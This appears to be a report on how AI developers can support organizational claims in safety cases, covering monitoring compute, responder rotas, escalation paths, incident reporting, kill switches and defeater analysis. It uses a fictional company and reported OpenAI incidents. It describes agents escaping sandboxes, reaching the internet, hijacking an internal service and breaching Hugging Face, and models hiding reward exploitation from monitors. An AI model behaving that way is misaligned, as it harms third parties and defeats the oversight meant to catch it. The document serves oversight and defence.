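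When OpenAI paused training in August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives a figure only for monitoring, which uses compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored".

The 20% is a share of the computing used for monitored inference. If that inference made up 30% of all the computing OpenAI ran, monitoring would use 6% of the total. The figure doesn't cover alignment research, and OpenAI cautions that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. The amount of computing used for monitoring rises and falls with the activity that OpenAI monitors, and the figure doesn't reserve any computing for the safety team.

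When a developer cuts the computing for a dangerous model, the freed computing doesn't necessarily go to safety work. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments. In the following week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the computing in the analysis, and the total fell by about 2%. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so some of the freed chips may have gone to safety, but the percentages don't show how many.

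An author should also find out who allocates the chips. Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls allocating them the hardest problem at the company. He leaves research computing to two colleagues, apparently Mark Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who both have to supply chips for research other than safety. The American Bazaar, citing the Financial Times, reports that Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left OpenAI in January after the company repeatedly refused his requests for more resources. His project was not about safety, but a safety team's chips shouldn't depend on requests that the company could refuse in the same way.

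Larkmoor therefore writes two claims about computing. The first is that at least 10% of all the chip-hours it uses each month go to jobs on a list the safety lead controls, and that nobody can take those hours back without her written consent. The second is that the tests for each release get the 40,000 chip-hours in their plan before the release decision. Without the second claim, Larkmoor could meet its monthly share by providing the chips only in the week after a launch.

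### Larkmoor's rota

A responder with a 40-hour contract who spends eight weeks a year on leave, ill or in training works an average of about 34 hours a week. Covering the post for 168 hours a week takes 4.9 such responders, so Larkmoor needs five, who together have about one spare hour a week.

Five responders can cover every shift but have no time for handovers. If each of the 21 weekly shifts overlaps the next by 15 minutes, so that the outgoing responder can explain the open alerts, the post needs about five more hours of work a week and a sixth person. If one of five responders resigns, about 33 hours a week have no cover, roughly four night shifts. Larkmoor decides to employ six and treat five as the minimum, so that one resignation would end the overlaps but leave every shift covered.

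The five also have to keep up with the alerts. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, the post can handle 72 in 24 hours. It can keep up with 60 alerts a day, but at 90 the backlog grows by 18 a day and reaches 126 after a week. Larkmoor can then no longer claim that its staffing is enough, although nobody has left.

Even 60 a day is less comfortable than it looks, because alerts come in bunches. Let *s* be the time an alert takes, *ρ* the fraction of the day the responder is busy (20/24, or 0.83), and *W* the average wait. A new alert waits for the responder to finish the current one, which takes *ρs*/2 on average, and then for the queue ahead of it. If alerts arrive at random and take equally long, the queue represents *ρW* minutes of work, so:

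W = ρW + ρs/2

W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ)) = 50 minutes

Larkmoor has promised to get 95% of top-severity alerts to someone with stop authority within 30 minutes, so it puts them at the front of the queue. As long as they are rare, they wait about eight minutes on average for the responder to finish the current alert, and the post can accept 60 alerts a day. Larkmoor could instead cap the load at 36 alerts a day, which would bring the average wait down to 10 minutes. The third claim is now that at least five trained responders staff one round-the-clock post, which receives no more than 60 alerts a day.

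Alert loads are likely to grow as developers monitor more. OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with its staff's use of its coding agent, Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When a model in training reached the internet on Sunday 20 September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitoring system raised it, so someone was evidently on duty on at least one weekend. A claim about staffing would need response times for every serious alert over several months.

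Larkmoor's reviewer puts the rota into a short baseline with the other functions on which the safety case depends:

| Function | Competence | Minimum | Claim that falls otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read alerts | Sorted 90% of planted alerts correctly in the last exercise | 5 on the rota, 1 always present | Serious alerts arrive in time |
| Switch off a running model | Has done it in a drill within six months | 3 on call in turn, 1 always reachable | Somebody can act on an alert |
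| Test the final checkpoint | Has found serious failures in an earlier model | 4 | Testing was sufficient |
| Hold a release | Can interpret the test results without help | 1, plus a deputy | The safety lead can hold a release |
| Maintain the filters | Can retrain a filter and confirm that it works | 2 | The safeguards still work |

### Ways these claims fail

A team can lose a function while keeping most of its staff. Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike, stopped working at OpenAI after he took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Kahn's sources said he had been the only member with enough standing to win arguments about computing, though one disputed that his absence caused the shortage, saying the team had been short from the start. The team had lost one person out of about 25, but a baseline that listed "secure the team's computing"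 as a function would have shown that nobody was performing it.

OpenAI lost more safety staff in October 2026. David Robinson resigned, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that the company also fired three safety researchers. A Russian news report in Kommersant, *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, says the three were accused of passing confidential information to an AI safety organization. OpenAI may have had good reason to fire them, but a safety case that relied on their work would still need to name who does it now.

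Some posts are listed as filled when the person named isn't available to do the work. Suppose one of Larkmoor's five responders is on parental leave and another hasn't finished training. The rota has five names, but the three who can work supply only about 102 of the week's 168 hours. The same problem arises when one person appears on three rotas, or when an "acting" head of testing has another full-time job. An assessor can catch most of these cases by comparing the rota with the record of who logged in to the alert system.

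Managers may also lend safety staff to a product launch, which is probably when they are most needed to run tests and respond to alerts. The Financial Times report described OpenAI moving staff and computing from experimental projects to ChatGPT. Those projects were long-term research, but a safety team could lose people to a popular product in the same way. Payroll records would still list the lent staff under the safety team, so the assessor has to ask them what they worked on last month. Larkmoor treats any loan longer than a week as a vacancy.

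The hardest case is safety work that a company hands to AI systems. OpenAI expects its models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because AI agents now handle much of that work. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene at least once. Most of these were not safety tasks, and agents may be better at checking alerts. Still, a developer that counts an agent as a responder has to argue in its safety case that the agent is reliable at that job.

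The nuclear industry's rules for contractors offer a partial answer. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) describes the expertise that a licensee must keep when others do its work. An "intelligent customer" knows enough to specify the work, supervise it and judge the result. An AI developer could likewise keep people who can tell a good investigation of an alert from a bad one, and have them regularly redo a sample of the agents' investigations. The comparison is imperfect because a contractor seldom shares the reactor's faults, while a monitor produced by the same training as the model it watches might overlook the behaviour that the training got wrong.

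AI systems can also make a staffing claim look true when it isn't. In OpenAI's monitoring, reviewer models and investigative agents decide which problems reach a person. If Larkmoor had a similar system and 90 alerts a day, it could lower the system's sensitivity until only 60 reached staff. The rota would look adequate again, but 30 alerts a day would go unread. Larkmoor therefore treats any change to that sensitivity as a change to its staffing baseline, and anyone proposing one must first show what the missing alerts would have contained.

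## Claims about escalation paths

Larkmoor's fourth claim was that 95% of top-severity alerts reach someone with stop authority within 30 minutes. Larkmoor could meet that threshold every quarter and still fail to stop a dangerous model, because the person who gets the alert may decide that it can wait.

A warning goes through five stages. A person or a monitoring system detects a problem, somebody sees the warning, somebody judges how serious it is, somebody acts, and the company tells the outsiders who need to know. Larkmoor's claim covers only the first two stages, but a safety case needs evidence about all five.

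Automated alerts and employees' concerns need separate claims because their escalation can fail in different ways. Staff may get too many alerts to read, or may read one without knowing whether they should stop the model. Employees may keep a concern to themselves, or take it to a manager whose project is the problem.

### The Hugging Face timeline

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident gives enough dates to reconstruct who knew what beforehand.

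| Date | What happened | Who knew or was in contact |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent exchanged messages with other agents and reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff, who advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage, and responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Incident responders |
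| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI, which asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A further alert | OpenAI's responders, who saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found the link and began containment | Hugging Face |
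| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident | The public |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. On-call staff investigated it and decided that the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this decision. If those staff had the authority to stop the evaluation, the alert would count as a success under Larkmoor's fourth claim.

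The decision was probably easier to defend in June than it is now. The evaluation measured whether models could hack, so signs of hacking had an innocent explanation. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Information also got lost between people. One team had seen an agent's messages in late May, and the June responders had seen that agents were using a message board. Yet in early July, neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. A more sensitive alarm would not have fixed this, because the team that noticed the messages in May needed to know whom to tell, and that person needed a reason to take the report seriously.

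OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days after responders found the compromised service, and agents reached the internet again the next day. A company can respond to every alert and still keep restarting evaluations with the same problem, so an escalation claim should name who can approve a restart and what that person must know first.

In August OpenAI was adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The protocol would define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must join the response, and who may pause an activity, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Those are the right gaps to fill, but a safety case citing the protocol that month would have had evidence only of OpenAI's plan to add it.

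### OpenAI's figures

Between August and November, OpenAI published several figures for the speed of its new escalation path. All are self-reported, and they measure time between different start and end points.

| Published | Figure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 30 minutes, as a target | Monitoring surfaces concerning activity | An alert goes out |
| August | 30 minutes, as a rule | Teams receive a top-priority page | They pause the activity unless they have shown that the alert is false |
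| October | Within 15 minutes, in one September case | A model reaches the internet | Monitoring flags it |
| October | 3 minutes, in the same case | Monitoring flags it | A person starts reviewing |
| October | Typically within 15 minutes | The initial alert | A high-priority alert reaches security and training staff |
| November | At most 35 seconds | Somebody or something orders a stop | The model produces no more output |

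The August figures come from OpenAI's post on pacing model development, and the October figures come from a report by NDTV Profit. An author cannot simply add the figures up, because "15 minutes" refers to detection in one row and paging in another.

The figures for alerts and paging also omit any delay before the monitor examines what the model did. According to NDTV Profit, a reviewer model checks frontier training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Until then, an agent on a long turn could presumably act for more than half an hour before the reviewer model checks its work. Training continues during an investigation, so a slow investigation gives the model more time to act.

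Fast paging does not help if the monitor misses a behaviour, which can happen when a model hides what it is doing. OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit their rewards while concealing this in their written reasoning. To avoid teaching models to hide, it leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags its behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that research by Anthropic and others has found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals.

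The pause rule is the most useful item in the table because it makes pausing the default when responders are unsure. Without it, a responder who can't make sense of an alert might wait for more information while the model continues. But OpenAI writes only that the teams "are expected to pause", so an author should ask who checks whether they did.

The rule also depends on what counts as a false positive. In June the suspicious activity was real, but responders had traced it to an evaluation. That alert could be called false because the evaluation explained the activity, or true because nobody had authorized the agents to behave that way. Larkmoor avoids this dispute by calling an alert false only if the activity did not happen or somebody had approved it in advance.

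### Two and a half hours in September

On 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was top priority, the August rule called for a pause about two hours earlier.

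OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The assumption about monitoring held. But detecting an escape doesn't end it, and OpenAI's summary of the safety case mentions no assumption about who would stop the run or how quickly. An author who had considered what happens after an alert might have added the claim that a run stops within an hour of a detected escape. A drill could then have shown whether the automatic stop worked.

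OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a system for halting research jobs, which it announced on 9 November, according to Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un „buton de oprire de urgență” pentru inteligența artificială*. Each job gets an identification number. Before answering a job's request, the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission. If somebody has revoked that permission, the job's code may keep running but gets no more output from the model. The 35-second delay occurs because the software briefly stores permissions instead of checking with Control Room on every request.

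The design doesn't rely on a researcher's code to shut itself down properly, which is sensible when researchers rewrite that code all the time. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* explains that the monitoring model can order a stop without waiting for a person in sufficiently serious cases. That could have avoided the September delay, if the monitor had judged the case serious enough.

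If a person has to decide whether to stop a model, the 35 seconds begin only after that decision. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many stops were caused by false alerts. A stop also can't undo what a model has already done.

OpenAI has also replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its newer monitoring. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging evidence about detection, but OpenAI already knew what had happened and had studied it for months.

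A replay can't show what the people who got the alert would have done. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the real break-in and let the evaluation continue. To use the replay as evidence for the whole escalation path, an author would need to give the same alert to responders who didn't know what had happened and see whether they stopped the run.

This may not apply to customers. OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for some outside uses of its most capable models, but NDTV Profit reports that this version does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Where the system supports it, the monitoring can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. A safety case for a released model would therefore need evidence about the customer's escalation path.

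### Larkmoor's time budget

Larkmoor's reviewer measures the total time from when a model escapes its environment to when it stops. Larkmoor assumes that an escaped model would need at least 120 minutes to cause serious harm. The table compares Larkmoor's weekday and Sunday times with OpenAI's September case, in minutes.

| Stage | Larkmoor, weekday | Larkmoor, Sunday | OpenAI, 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
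| Monitoring detects the escape | 15 | 15 | Up to 15 |
| A person responds | 5 | 90 | 3 |
| Somebody decides, and the model stops | 30 + 1 | 30 + 1 | About 150 |
| Total | 51 | 136 | Up to about 168 |

On a weekday, Larkmoor stops the model with 69 minutes to spare. On a Sunday, the person with authority to stop it has left her phone in a coat and answers after 90 minutes. The model stops 16 minutes too late, so the claim that Larkmoor can stop it before serious harm fails, even though the monitoring and the off switch worked. OpenAI's September response would also have missed Larkmoor's limit, but its delay came after a person had responded.

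The five-minute weekday response depends on the responder dropping any alert already open. Finishing that alert first could add 20 minutes, a delay Larkmoor can tolerate on a weekday.

The fourth claim could conceal the Sunday problem. Suppose Larkmoor has 40 top-severity alerts in a quarter. The 38 on weekdays arrive on time, and the two on weekends each take 90 minutes. Larkmoor still meets its floor, because 38 out of 40 is 95%, even though every weekend alert arrives too late. Larkmoor should count night and weekend alerts separately.

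Larkmoor should also make sure that stopping a model doesn't depend on reaching one person by phone. Somebody is always at its alert post, so the company lets every responder pause a running model but leaves the decision to restart it to someone more senior. As a backup, the model pauses automatically if nobody answers within 15 minutes of the alert. The total is then 15 + 15 + 1, or 31 minutes, even if nobody at the post responds. In August, OpenAI was working on something similar for evaluations. Larkmoor will lose some training time to false alarms, and it should decide in advance how much it can tolerate, or somebody will switch the backup off after a few of them.

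Adding up typical times can also make a path look more reliable than it is. If each of the four stages finishes within its allotted time in 95% of cases, and delays are independent, all four finish on time in only about 81% of cases (0.95⁴). The 69 spare minutes will absorb many of the delays, but Larkmoor needs to measure times for the whole path to find out how many.

The 120-minute limit needs evidence too. The 30 hours in the Hugging Face replay would give responders ample time, but that figure comes from one incident with particular models, and the next model may work faster, leaving them less time. Larkmoor has to derive its limit from tests of how quickly its own model can complete an attack.

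### Fifty-nine drills

Larkmoor wants to claim that at least 95% of serious alerts lead to a stop within 120 minutes. It has too few real alerts to rely on, so it runs drills. If the true success rate were exactly 95%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, Larkmoor needs a run of successes long enough to make that chance at most 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

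n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

Larkmoor therefore needs 59 drills without a failure. If it had planned to allow one failure, it would need 93. At the same confidence, twelve successful monthly drills support a success rate of only about 78%.

At one drill a week, 59 drills take more than a year, and by then Larkmoor will have different responders and probably a different model. At two a week, they would take about seven months. Larkmoor could also claim only a 90% success rate, which 29 successes in a row would be enough to support. Larkmoor can test the off switch automatically as often as it likes and save the full drills for the stages that involve people.

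The calculation assumes that the drills are independent and resemble the alerts the claim covers. If all fifty-nine drills take place on Tuesday mornings, they support a claim only about alerts on Tuesday mornings. Staff who know that a drill is coming will keep their phones nearby, so Larkmoor should choose the times at random and tell as few people as possible.

The content of the drills matters at least as much. OpenAI's people saw the warnings promptly in June and September but had trouble judging them. A drill in which responders read on screen that a model is stealing passwords wouldn't test that judgement. Some drills should have a plausible innocent explanation, as the June alert did, and others should involve an automatic stop that fails. Larkmoor also needs to include some false alarms, or responders could pass every drill by stopping everything.

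### Employees' concerns

Some warnings start with a person, such as a tester who thinks a colleague's results are too good. For these, Measure 8.3 of the EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues, gives examples of a healthy risk culture. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns and know the channels for doing so. People use the internal channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks on reasonable grounds.

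The retaliation example is too narrow for an escalation path because it concerns information given to "competent authorities". It doesn't mention an engineer who complains to her manager and then gets a poor review, although other laws may protect her. It also might not cover the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October over alleged leaks to a safety organization, which is not a public authority. Their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they say and to whom.

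California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to have a reasonable process through which staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can anonymously report serious dangers or breaches of the Act. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

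Those intervals suit an investigation but are too long for a tester who discovers two days before a release that it is dangerous. The required process also covers only some employees, and a programmer outside the safety team may be the one who notices the danger. Larkmoor therefore opens its channel to everyone, including contractors. A concern about a running model goes to the alert post at once. A concern about a coming release goes within a working day to the safety lead, who must answer it in writing before the release. A concern about the safety lead goes to the chair of the board.

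If nobody uses the escalation channel for a year, there may have been no safety problems to report, or staff may have been afraid to report them. The safety lead's empty log of holds is ambiguous in the same way. Staff may also have settled everything by talking to each other, thought that reporting was pointless, or not known that the channel existed.

An anonymous survey can help separate these explanations by asking respondents whether they had a serious safety concern this year and whether they told anybody who could act on it. If 140 people answer and none had a concern, the silence is mildly reassuring. If 21 had one and 15 of them told nobody, Larkmoor has a problem that it couldn't see from its empty inbox. The survey should ask those 15 why, because people who never heard of the channel need a different remedy from people who expect to lose their jobs if they use it.

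Frightened staff may not trust the survey either, particularly if only four people work on a project and everyone can guess who wrote a comment. An outside assessor could run the survey, withhold results from very small teams and interview people who have left. The assessor could also check whether staff raised concerns elsewhere. If they took three safety problems to journalists and none to the internal channel, they evidently had concerns but chose not to report them internally.

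More reports don't necessarily mean more danger, since people often speak up once they see that it works. A manager with a target for the number of reports could also inflate the count with trivial complaints. Larkmoor does better to track each serious concern from when it is raised until somebody with authority answers it, and to check later how the person who raised it has fared.

### Telling people outside

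Companies must send some warnings to outside authorities. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, signatories send an initial report to the European AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. In California, companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to an authority such as the police if there is an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

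| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
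| California SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident covered by the Act | 72 hours |

The same event may be reportable in one jurisdiction but not in another. The Code's five-day rule covers theft of a model whether or not anybody gets hurt, but SB 53 counts the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Larkmoor can't leave its responders to work this out during an incident, so it names a lawyer who is on call with them.

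The Code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so slow internal escalation also delays the external report. OpenAI's agents finished breaking into Hugging Face on 13 July, and OpenAI found evidence of their involvement on 20 July. Under the five-day rule, an initial report would have been due by 25 July. If OpenAI had recognized its agents' work on 13 July, the report would have been due by 18 July. Larkmoor removes part of this delay by starting the deadline period when any employee has good reason to suspect the model, even if executives take another week to agree.

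A company doesn't need to understand an incident fully before reporting it. Samwald and colleagues ask for the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The root cause can follow in later reports, which are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, with a final report within 60 days after that. The Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one excuse for waiting.

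Warnings can also come from outside the company. The Code asks signatories to make it easier for users and other third parties to report serious incidents, including by telling them about any direct reporting channel. Hugging Face had announced its break-in four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, and OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face to ask about OpenAI's own data. Larkmoor's alert post therefore takes calls from other companies. When one reports an attack, a responder checks whether Larkmoor's model could have carried it out.

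## How to write defeaters and weigh their effect

A reviewer who doubts one of Larkmoor's claims needs a way to record the doubt, check whether it is justified and work out how much of the safety case it affects. One approach, eliminative argumentation, builds the whole case around doubts. Whoever writes the case lists the ways the system could be unsafe and tries to rule out each one. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) traces the approach to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false.

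Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* applied the principle to assurance cases, which include safety cases, because engineers had no agreed way to explain how much confidence a case deserved. Goodenough's *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015) defines confidence as the "absence of doubt", so confidence grows as a case's author finds and eliminates doubts. The weakness is that an author can eliminate only the doubts that somebody has thought of.

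A little evidence from industry suggests that the approach helps. BlackBerry QNX, a software company, prepared conventional assurance cases for its operating system in six of the years from 2010 to 2016, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For its 2018 certification, it switched to eliminating doubts. The company reports that this let it question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, and that the case seemed more honest. This is one company's opinion of its own work, and it doesn't show that the product became safer.

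### Doubting the claim, the evidence or the inference

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the usual names for the three kinds of defeater, and Larkmoor has an example of each.

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim might be false. Larkmoor claims that only the board can overrule the safety lead, but an email shows the chief executive telling engineers to ship during one of her holds.
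- An undermining defeater is a reason why evidence might be unreliable. The alert log gives a response time of 12 minutes, but its clock starts when a responder opens the alert, which may be an hour after the monitor raised it.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from evidence to claim. All five responders passed their exam, but the exam covered a monitoring system that Larkmoor has since replaced. The exam records are accurate and the responders may well be competent, but the records no longer show it.

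What the author needs to repair depends on the kind of defeater. For example, better evidence answers an undermining defeater but does not help if the claim itself is false.

Writing an organizational premise as a claim can also change the kind of defeater it faces. In the hospital example, the fact that testers had four days was an undercutting defeater. If the case claims that testers had 20 days, the same fact rebuts that claim.

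### Recording and resolving a doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method for building and challenging assurance cases that includes a systematic search for defeaters. A reader can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, and it may start out as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The claim in question and every claim above it, up to the top, then count as unsupported, and the case stays open until somebody deals with the doubt.

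An unsupported claim may still be true. If Larkmoor's testers ran out of time, the model may still be harmless, but Larkmoor has lost its reason for saying so. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that treating the top claim as false would be a logical fallacy, since the failure of one argument for a conclusion doesn't prove the conclusion false.

An investigator then turns the vague doubt into a specific one, with its own small argument for or against it. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the original claim stands. If it sustains the defeater, the author must change the safety case, change the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk. The author can accept the flaw only if it is suitably insignificant, and only with a written justification that covers its likelihood and impact. In every case, the author can keep the defeater as a comment so that later readers with the same doubt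 can see how it was resolved.

A refutation needs something new. If a reviewer doubts that the safety lead has authority and Larkmoor replies that she does, it has only repeated its original claim. Larkmoor has to undermine the evidence for the doubt, for instance by showing that the email about shipping during a hold was forged, or that the board had already lifted the hold.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the process with an electrician who argues that a newly installed light works because the bulb, switch and wiring all work. A reviewer objects that any of the three could fail next week. When the objection is investigated, it turns out that the customer wanted a light that would keep working, but the claim didn't include this. The electrician therefore expands the case to cover the future too.

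Authors can abuse the method by raising weak doubts that are easy to refute. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording each defeater's underlying assumption, its severity and the rationale for including or dismissing it. The rationale matters most when somebody dismisses a defeater, because it lets a reader check the reasoning. Larkmoor's reviewer uses those fields and adds a few of her own.

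| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The testers wrote a short plan because they already knew the launch date. |
| Target | The step from "the testers completed the plan" to "testing was sufficient" |
| Kind | Undercutting |
| Rationale | Managers set the date nine days before the testers finished the plan. |
| Underlying assumption | Testers who know the date will leave out tests that don't fit. |
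| Severity | High, because three other claims rely on the same tests |
| What would refute it | Earlier drafts of the plan with the same tests in them |
| Finding | The first draft had three more tests. Two were duplicates. The testers cut the third, on tasks lasting several hours, for lack of time. |

The investigation sustains part of the defeater. Larkmoor can run the missing test, narrow its claim to short tasks, or try to justify the gap as a residual risk, which would be hard if customers will use the model for long tasks.

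The reviewer also has to judge whether the evidence she finds is any good. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest comparing how likely the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Suppose the testers sign a statement that nobody hurried them. They would sign it 95% of the time if it were true and perhaps 80% of the time if it were false, because their manager will read it. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2 and its logarithm is close to zero, so the statement is very weak evidence. Identical early drafts of the plan might turn up 90% of the time if nobody had hurried the testers but only 20% of the time if somebody had, a ratio of 4.5. These percentages are guesses, but they show why the reviewer asked for drafts instead of signatures.

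### One premise beneath several tests

Most technical doubts affect one branch of a safety case. For example, a bug in the software that scores a hacking test casts doubt on that test but not on interviews with biologists. A doubt about the developer can affect many branches at once, because the same people produced most of the evidence, under the same deadline and budget. If the testers were short of time, they were probably short of it for every test.

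Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and Larkmoor runs three different tests that could reveal it. Each test catches the flaw with probability 0.9 if testing time was sufficient and 0.5 if it was not. Larkmoor is 90% confident that the time was sufficient. The tests succeed or fail independently of one another, given whether the time was sufficient.

If there was enough time, each test misses the flaw with probability 0.1, so all three miss it with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. If there was not, all three miss it with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. Weighting the two possibilities by their chances gives:

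P(all miss) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0134

A careless author would average first. Each test catches the flaw with an overall probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.86, and therefore misses it with probability 0.14. Treating the three tests as independent then gives:

0.14³ ≈ 0.0027

That is about a fifth of the correct figure, because it ignores that one miss makes the others more likely. The first test misses the flaw 14% of the time. A miss makes it more likely that testing was hurried, which raises the chance that the second test also misses to 24%. If both miss, the chance that the third does too is 39%. Multiplying the three unrounded probabilities gives 0.0134 again.

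These numbers are hypothetical and illustrate the structure of the argument. Nobody has published detection rates for hurried and unhurried tests at an AI company.

About 93% of the 0.0134 chance of missing the flaw comes from the one case in ten in which testing time was short. A fourth test of the same kind would cut the chance from 1.34% to 0.63%. If Larkmoor instead investigated the testing time and raised its confidence in the premise from 90% to 99%, the chance would fall to 0.22%.

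A shared premise makes a case weaker than it looks when the safeguards back each other up, as the three tests do here, since any one of them can reveal the flaw. If Larkmoor needed all three to succeed, for example because each looked for a different flaw, the averaged figure would be 0.86³, or 0.64. The correct figure would be higher, at 0.67, because a shared premise also makes the tests more likely to succeed together. An author should therefore look hardest for shared premises wherever the case relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses.

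The author can find dependencies that safeguards share by listing, for each test or safeguard, who ran it, who could have cut it short, which deadline applied and which software recorded the result. If an item appears under two safeguards meant to back each other up, it should be stated as a single claim that both branches of the argument cite, so that a doubt about it applies to both.

### Trying the method on a cyber case

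In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues. They expanded the claim about novel attacks into a promise that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. All the details were hypothetical.

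One defeater was evidence that novel attacks by people have gone unnoticed for weeks. The other, an organizational defeater, was that executives under pressure to keep the system online had not followed the shutdown protocol. The developer had tested the protocol successfully, but a drill, like a one-day hold on a minor release, may put too little at stake to show what executives would do under pressure.

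Barrett and colleagues assigned confidences from 0.6 to 0.9 to the fragment's seven parts. Assurance 2.0 has two ways to combine such figures. Multiplying them gave 0.17 for the seven-day claim. The more cautious way subtracts each confidence from one to get a doubt, then subtracts the sum of the doubts from one. The doubts added up to 1.5, giving a result of −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to zero.

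Multiplication assumes that the parts are independent, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they might not be, since one team and one budget could cover monitoring, revision and shutdown. They list the same assumption for adding up doubts, but that method doesn't need it. The chance that at least one part fails never exceeds the sum of the parts' separate chances of failing, even if the failures are related. Adding up doubts is therefore a safe way to combine claims that must all be true, though in a large case the resulting confidence soon falls to zero.

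Barrett and colleagues tried estimating the individual confidences with the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the others' estimates and then revise their own. They had no human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final answer gave more weight to instances that had changed their estimates less.

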